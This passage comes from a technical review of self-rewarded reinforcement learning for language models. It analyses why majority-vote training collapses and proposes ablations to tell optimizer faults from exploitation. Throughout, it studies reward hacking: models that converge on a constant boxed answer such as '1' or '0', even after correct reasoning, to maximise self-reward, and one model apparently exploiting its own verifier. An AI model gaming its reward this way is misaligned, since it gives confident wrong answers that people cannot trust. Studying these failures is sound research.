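The substitution in the Transformer supports this reading, because the new rule also earned a high self-reward. But all the confident rules earn about the same reward, so the strength of the shared patterns, rather than differences in reward, probably determined which rule came next.

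### Withholding the reward from the answer tokens

In August 2026, Ye and colleagues tried to block the most direct way that training can lead to a constant answer. Their method, outcome-masked GRPO, still uses the final answers to compute the reward, but the tokens inside `\boxed{}` receive no gradient from the reward or the KL penalty. If a solution ends in `\boxed{142}`, the update can make its reasoning more or less likely but doesn't directly change the probability of "142".

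They replaced the majority-vote reward with the share of answers in the group that agree, plus 1 for an answer in a readable box. To estimate that share better, they had the model compare pairs of its solutions and give a quick answer after each comparison. These changes could have improved training by themselves, so the most important comparison is the one that keeps them and removes only the mask.

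The experiments used 7,500 MATH problems, a KL coefficient of 0.005 and three models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. Under the ordinary majority vote, Qwen3-1.7B-Base ended up answering 1 to almost every problem. Its average training reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996, out of a maximum of 2, while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of problems for which 1 was correct.

With the mask, training stayed stable for ten passes through the data, or about 590 steps. Removing only the mask brought the collapse back. Ye and colleagues also tried letting a fraction of the reward gradient reach the answer tokens:

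| Share of the reward gradient on answer tokens | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | Stable |
| 0.25 | Nearly the same as 0 |
| 0.50 | Gradual decline |
| 0.75 | Rapid collapse |

This resembles Ding's experiment with the output bias. Parameters that raise the probability of "1" in the answer box affect every problem, and the mask removes the strongest signal they receive.

On nine benchmarks, the masked 1.7B model averaged 35.2%, close to the label control's 35.6%. The majority-vote model averaged 32.6% at its best checkpoint, before the collapse. The larger Qwen3-14B-Base declined less under the majority vote, from a peak of 79.8% on the validation problems to 75.1%. With the mask, it peaked at 80.6% and ended at 80.3%.

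The label control, whose reward was correct, was stable without a mask, so reward gradients on the answer tokens were harmful only in combination with the self-reward. This is evidence against an optimization pathology, which the mask's success might otherwise suggest because the mask changes the update but not the reward.

### Can the reasoning collapse instead?

Even with the mask, the model could collapse by learning to reason its way to the same answer on every problem, and the self-reward would still be high. Ye and colleagues offer a theorem that rules this out. Suppose collapsed reasoning departs from the reference policy at a set $S$ of token positions, and each departure adds at least $c$ to the KL penalty before the coefficient is applied. The total is then at least $c|S|$. If $S$ is a fixed fraction of the solution, the penalty grows in proportion to the solution's length. They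 conclude that the only viable way to raise the reward is to reason better.

The weakest assumption is the fixed fraction. A model could reason normally for 1,000 tokens and then write "so the answer is 1" just before the box. The mask doesn't cover that sentence. If the reference model would write that answer there once in a million times, the KL penalty at a coefficient of 0.005 is the same 0.07 as before, however long the solution is. Models sometimes state an answer before the final one, and *Video-HopChain* (2026) describes a video model that drafts its answer inside its reasoning.

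Large changes in accuracy can also come from few tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with versions trained on correct answers. Training hardly changed the predictions at more than 83% of token positions in one version and 98% in another. Letting the second version choose an average of 38 tokens in each solution the base model wrote, less than 4% of the total, raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 8% to over 25%. These models improved instead of collapsing, and the number of decisive tokens may still grow with length. But a fraction this small would make the cost in the theorem much lower.

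Even a penalty that does grow with length may be too small to matter. If every token in a 1,000-token solution shifts by 0.05 nats, the penalty at a coefficient of 0.005 is 0.25, while raising agreement from 50% to 100% adds 0.5 to the reward. Such a penalty doesn't always protect the reasoning. The self-certainty run by Ye and colleagues, which apparently used the same coefficient, collapsed into repetition even though KL divergence rose sharply.

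The theorem also doesn't show that the answer tokens stay the same. The mask removes their direct gradient, but the same network weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training on the reasoning can still change the answer. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. The mask also removes the KL penalty from the answer tokens, so if the answer drifts, no penalty on those tokens pulls it back towards the reference.

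Ye and colleagues' experiments are more reassuring than their theorem. With the mask, final answers stayed about as varied as in the label control, and divergence from the reference remained low for both the answers and the reasoning. An evaluator judged that the reasoning supported the answer in 80% of solutions to AIME 2025 problems with the mask, compared with 50% under the majority vote. Their measure of how consistent the reasoning was within each group stayed at zero. Because it never rose above zero, the measure probably detects only near-identical reasoning and could miss a repeated closing sentence, but a constant answer would have reduced the variety of answers.

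The mask blocked one form of collapse, and no other appeared within ten passes. This is weak evidence against exploitation, because the mask also removes the incentive's most direct effect on the model, and the remaining route may be slower. It is unclear whether the KL penalty helped, since Ye and colleagues list only one coefficient and no masked run without a penalty.

Their other experiments show that training can ruin a model quickly when the reward depends on the reasoning itself. They trained the 1.7B model on scores from three separate models that judge reasoning steps, again without using correct answers. Accuracy on the validation problems fell from about 53% to between 0% and 2.2% within about 40 training steps.

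## Which other experiments separate the two causes better?

Experiments that change only the reward separate the two causes better than regularizer ablations do, because they leave any fault in the optimizer in place. When researchers replaced the majority vote with correct answers, or froze the votes before training, the collapse did not occur. Changing the training settings mostly changed when the collapse occurred, and that result is much harder to interpret.

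### Replacing or freezing the votes

In Shafayat et al.'s experiment, the control run trained with ground-truth labels kept improving after the majority-vote run had collapsed. He et al. made the same comparison with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, without a KL or entropy term in either run. Their majority-vote run matched or beat the control at first and then declined, so a badly implemented penalty can't be the general explanation.

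But a label control can't rule out a fault that appears only under self-reward. For instance, an optimizer might work with fixed targets but fail when the targets come from a majority vote and change during training.

Freezing the votes is a closer comparison. Shafayat and colleagues had the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer the problems, stored its majority answers and then trained against them. Training was much more stable than with ordinary majority voting, and performance was comparable. The stored labels contain the model's original mistakes, and the reward is still 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, but the model can no longer change the labels. If "1" is the stored label for 2% of the problems, answering "1" to everything earns an average reward of 0.02, whereas it would earn 1 if the labels came from the model's current votes.

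Wrong labels alone don't seem to cause the collapse, at least in Qwen models on mathematics and science. Rahman and colleagues took 2,048 problems and replaced some of the correct answers with the model's most common wrong answer out of 96 samples. The Qwen models kept their gains with up to 70% of the labels replaced. Llama models on the same subjects, and a Qwen model on graph puzzles, got worse once half the labels were wrong.

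He and colleagues used majority-vote rewards to train a model on 32 problems for which nearly all of its initial majority answers were wrong. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers was right and the self-reward was converging, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC had improved. A model can therefore become confident in wrong answers to its training problems without getting worse at other problems.

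Freezing the votes removes both the moving target and the model's chance to earn reward by moving it. The self-reward helps separate these two possible causes. If the model couldn't keep up with a moving target, its self-reward should fall, but in these collapses it rose.

Stale samples can also ruin a model without any moving votes, as the earlier run with votes fixed in advance showed. Four results together suggest that either problem is enough:

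| | Votes change with the model | Votes fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh samples at each update | Collapse after 400 to 600 steps (Shafayat and colleagues) | Stable (Shafayat and colleagues) |
| Many updates on old samples | Collapse within 20 steps (He and colleagues) | Accuracy falls to zero (He and colleagues) |

The two rows use different set-ups, so this isn't a single controlled experiment. The comparison still shows why it can be wrong to ask whether the optimizer or the reward was at fault in the bottom-left run, which had problems with both.

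### Making the votes pass a check

*JURY-RL* adds a check to the majority vote. A program translates the problem and its majority answer into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and looks for a proof. If it finds one, the samples with that answer get a reward of 1. The translation can go wrong, and only 84.5% of the answers the check accepted were correct.

The most useful experiment varies what happens when there is no proof. The optimizer and the KL coefficient of 0.005 stay the same. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, in percent:

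| Reward without a proof | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GSM8K | CRUX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7 | 41.1 | 75.2 | 90.1 | 52.0 |
| 1 for a randomly chosen answer | 8.8 | 30.7 | 60.7 | 82.7 | 43.5 |
| 1 for the majority answer | 0.0 | 14.8 | 51.4 | 90.5 | 54.8 |
| Label control | 18.3 | 46.5 | 75.1 | 90.8 | 53.7 |

Giving no reward also removes the gradient on unproved problems, so it could have worked because it made fewer updates. The random reward controls for this well because it keeps the updates but removes the incentive to agree. It lowered every score, including those on CRUX, a code test, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

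Rewarding the unproved majority answer ruined performance on competition mathematics but left GSM8K and CRUX scores intact. General damage to the model should have lowered the GSM8K and CRUX scores too, so the pattern fits better with the model exploiting the vote, mainly on hard problems. Qwen3-1.7B-Base showed the same pattern. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the majority reward made little difference compared with no reward.

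This comparison has a serious problem, though. Rewarding the majority answer whether or not it has a proof is the same as majority-vote training, yet the separate majority-vote baseline in *JURY-RL* scored 38.7% on AMC and 71.0% on MATH-500, far above the 14.8% and 51.4% in the table. *JURY-RL* attributes the gap to reinforcing votes that failed verification, but the two rewards are identical by the paper's own formula. Either the programs or the chosen checkpoints differed, or chance made one run collapse and not the other, and we can't tell which from single runs.

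The method that *JURY-RL* recommends gives unproved majorities a small penalty and rewards the more popular of the remaining answers. In the perfect-squares example, with four 9s, three 8s and one 44, the correct 8s would get an advantage of +0.84, compared with −1 under the plain majority vote. The 9s would get −0.02 and the 44 −2.42. The runner-up won't always be right. The method scored 47.3% on AMC, slightly above the label control, and its validation accuracy rose steadily throughout training.

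Comparing a model's answers to two versions of a problem is a weaker check than a proof. In the paraphrase method of Zhang and colleagues, a model that answers 0 to both versions still gets full reward. This exploit is harder to find but yields the same reward, so if exploitation causes collapse, the method should delay it. Training was stable on MATH and collapsed on DAPO, which is consistent with that prediction.

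Their slowly updated teacher also leaves the exploit in place, because it eventually copies the student. Its stability on both datasets might therefore not last in a longer run. Combining the two methods raised Qwen3-8B-Base to 54.1% on AMC, compared with 49.1% for the ordinary majority vote and 54.2% for the label control.

Self-generated rewards don't always lead to collapse. He and colleagues trained models on Countdown arithmetic puzzles and had them judge their own solutions, which is much easier than finding them. Around step 200, the judgments became less accurate, which they interpret as the model trying to exploit its own verifier. Accuracy then recovered, and the true reward kept rising throughout.

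### Changing the training settings

He and colleagues varied several training settings under the majority vote:

| Setting | Collapsed soonest | Lasted longest |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-batch, out of 64 problems per step | 1 problem: within 20 steps | 64 problems: stable for one pass |
| Samples per problem | 32: within 180 steps; 16: within 220 steps | 8 or fewer: stable for one pass |
| Problems in the training set | 512 or more: collapse within 600 steps | 128 or fewer: stable for 600 steps |

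The small mini-batch may have sped up exploitation as well as adding noise, so its result is not clear evidence of a pathology. With a mini-batch of 1, each step makes 64 updates, so the run made 1,280 updates in the 20 steps before it collapsed. If each step of the run with the most stable settings made one update, that run collapsed after about 1,000, a similar number.

Self-certainty training hardly reacted to the mini-batch size, so dozens of updates per batch don't ruin this model under every reward. A control run trained with labels and a mini-batch of 1 would be a better test, but the mini-batch comparisons covered only self-rewards.

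Varying the number of samples per problem is more informative because the two explanations predict opposite effects. Larger groups give a less noisy estimate of the gradient, so they should delay a collapse caused by noise. They should hasten a collapse caused by exploitation, because they keep producing a training signal for longer. When 90% of a model's answers agree, 43% of groups of eight are unanimous and produce no gradient, compared with 3% of groups of 32. Collapse came sooner with larger groups, which counts against noise as the cause. This result doesn't rule out every pathology, since GRPO also penalizes a single dissenting answer more heavily in a larger group.

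Every run in the dataset comparison took 600 steps of 32 problems, which is 600 passes through the smallest set and just over one through the largest. Across three random seeds, every run on 512 problems collapsed and none on 32 did. Neither the optimizer settings nor the number of steps can explain this difference alone. But a small set soon produces groups of answers that all agree, which leave an unstable optimizer nothing to amplify, so training on a small set should be stable under either cause.

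Training on correct answers provides a rough control. When Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen models on correct answers to between 8 and 2,048 mathematics problems, performance on similar problems hardly depended on the size of the set. Larger sets therefore seem to be dangerous only with self-reward, as Ding's theory of a shared push also predicts.

Problem difficulty also matters. Shafayat and colleagues trained on the easiest third of DAPO, about 5,800 problems (far more than 512), and the run stayed stable for nearly 1,100 steps, well past the point where training on the full set had failed. They caution that longer training could still cause a collapse.

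The speed of a collapse, like the delays under a KL penalty, is weak evidence about its cause, because many settings affect both how fast the optimizer raises the reward and how noisy its updates are. Timing is useful mainly when the two causes would shift it in opposite directions, as with group size, or when a label control shows what the same change does under a correct reward.

### Measuring what the model collapsed into

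He et al. define a model's collapse step as the first step at which "reward accuracy" falls below 1%. Reward accuracy is the share of samples whose self-reward equals the reward an answer key would give them. This is a good way to separate agreement on wrong answers from plain breakdown.

Suppose a broken model gives eight different wrong answers to a problem. One of them wins the vote by a tie-break and earns a reward of 1, while the other seven correctly earn 0, so reward accuracy is 87.5%. If the model gives the same wrong answer eight times, all eight samples wrongly earn 1 and reward accuracy is 0. Reward accuracy can fall below 1% only if the model is almost unanimous and almost always wrong.

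Seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families reached this point with a mini-batch of 1, after 14 to 195 steps. Stale samples probably sped up the collapse in some runs, but even those models ended in a state that earns nearly the maximum self-reward. Changing the mini-batch or group size affected when the models collapsed, but mostly the same models lasted longest.

Models that lasted longer before collapsing also gained more from training on correct answers. He and colleagues attribute this to how well a model's initial confidence matches correctness. The correlation could also mean that some models are easier to train, so it doesn't favour either cause.

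### What the outputs add

Transcripts can show which part of the model's behaviour changed. Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on science problems with a majority vote and a KL coefficient of 0.001. Accuracy rose for a while and collapsed after about 500 steps. They print excerpts from two solutions at step 846:

- One problem asks for a sucrose solution of a given concentration. The model correctly calculates that it needs 0.2 moles, or 68.4 grams, and then gives 0 as its final answer.
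- The other asks for the maximum speed of a wheel driven by a torque $\tau_0$ against friction proportional to its speed. The model correctly derives $\tau_0/k$, where $k$ is the friction coefficient, and again answers 0.

Both solutions earned the full self-reward of 1.0. This run's accuracy and reward curves would look much like those of the `\boxed{1}` run, where the text before the answer was random. Only the outputs show that this model could still do the physics and had changed just the final answer, the only part the vote counts. An optimizer fault would be unlikely to leave the reasoning intact and replace only the final answers, all with the same number.

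However, these two examples were chosen to illustrate reward hacking and come from well after the collapse began. Stronger evidence would come from having a second model read every solution with the final answer removed and record which answer the reasoning supports. If the reasoning still supports the correct answer about as often as it did at peak accuracy, while the official accuracy falls to zero, the damage is confined to the final answer. If both measures fall together, the result is ambiguous, because reward hacking can also let the reasoning drift.

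Rahman and colleagues already have a similar tool. They asked OpenAI's o3 model to judge whether a solution's reasoning supports its answer, and compared its labels on 16 solutions with those of two other models. Agreement was 0.75 with one and 0.65 with the other, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They applied the tool to training on correct answers, but it would also suit a self-rewarded run that is collapsing.

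### A better ablation

A more decisive experiment would train two models at every KL coefficient, one rewarded for matching the majority vote and the other for correct answers, with everything else equal. The program should subtract the $K_1$ estimate from the reward and not divide by the group's standard deviation, so that the strength of the penalty is easy to interpret. The reference should be a fixed copy of the starting model.

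The coefficients should include 0, a light value such as 0.005, and several values around the point where the exploit stops being worthwhile. That point can be predicted in advance. The first run without a penalty reveals which constant answer the model adopts. The boundary of 0.078 calculated earlier was for a constant answer that the reference gives once in a million tries. If the reference gives it with probability $q$ instead, the boundary becomes

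$$\beta = \frac{1}{\ln(0.4/q)}.$$

The predicted coefficient is 0.27 for an answer given once in a hundred tries and 0.12 for one given once in ten thousand. Answers such as 0 and 1 are common in mathematics, so the higher values may be realistic. If the reasoning also changes, the exploit incurs a larger KL penalty and the boundary is lower. If collapse stops near the predicted coefficient, that would be good evidence of exploitation, whereas stopping at 0.005 would suggest a pathology.

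Each run should last about three times as long as the unpenalized run takes to collapse. Groups of 32 make this feasible. If the unpenalized run again collapses within 180 steps, 540 steps (about two passes through DAPO) are enough.

Each experiment needs several seeds. If 70% of unpenalized runs collapse, a single penalized run has a 30% chance of surviving even when the penalty does nothing. Three such runs would all survive only 2.7% of the time.

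Experimenters should also compare the runs at equal KL divergence from the starting model and measure that divergence separately for the answer and the reasoning, because an overall average can hide a collapse. In the dataset experiment, the stable run on 32 problems reached a divergence of 0.057, and the collapsed run on 512 problems reached only about twice that.

Self-reward, accuracy and the three entropies should be plotted together. If self-reward rises while marginal answer entropy falls, this suggests that the model is giving the same answer to every problem. If the answers to each problem scatter and self-reward falls, the model has probably simply broken down. Repeating the experiment with an entropy bonus also requires measuring the entropies. The bonus should apply to the final answers and have its own label control.

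Two further tests start from an existing run. The first forks the run just before it collapses, copying both the model and the optimizer's internal state. One copy continues to use the majority vote as its reward, one switches to correct answers, and one keeps using the votes recorded at the fork. If only the first copy collapses, the optimizer was still working at the fork. The fork has to come before the answers become unanimous, because if every answer in a group is the same wrong one, they all score 0 against an answer key and the group provides no gradient.

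The second test adds the penalty after the collapse. While the answers are unanimous, even a light penalty will start to pull the model back. Under exploitation, the vote should favor the constant answer as soon as answers begin to differ, so a light penalty should leave the model close to that answer. A penalty above the boundary should bring back varied answers. If a light penalty restores both varied answers and accuracy, the reward was probably not keeping the model at its constant answer.

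| Observation | Favours a pathology | Favours exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Label control without a penalty | Also collapses | Keeps improving |
| Lowest coefficient that prevents collapse | Light, and similar for both rewards | Close to the predicted boundary |
| Accuracy at equal KL divergence | Higher with the penalty | About the same with and without it |
| Self-reward as accuracy falls | Falls or stays flat | Rises |
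| Switching to correct answers before the collapse | Collapse continues | Accuracy recovers |
| Light penalty added after the collapse | Accuracy recovers | Constant answer persists |

No single row is conclusive. Researchers have carried out some of these steps, but not the full design:

| Step | Done in the studies discussed here? |
|---|---|
| Label control at one KL setting | Yes, several times |
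| Both rewards across a range of coefficients | No, only one reward at a time |
| Penalized runs long past the unpenalized collapse | No clear case |
| Several seeds | For dataset size and the rare-answer bonus, but apparently not for the KL comparisons |
| Comparison at equal KL divergence | Only with learned reward models |
| Self-reward, accuracy and all three entropies together | Partly, with marginal answer entropy usually missing |
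| Fork before the collapse | No |
| Penalty added after the collapse | Only in theory, for simplified models |

The fork would take the least compute of the missing experiments, because it needs one run that is already heading for collapse and a few hundred extra training steps for each copy.
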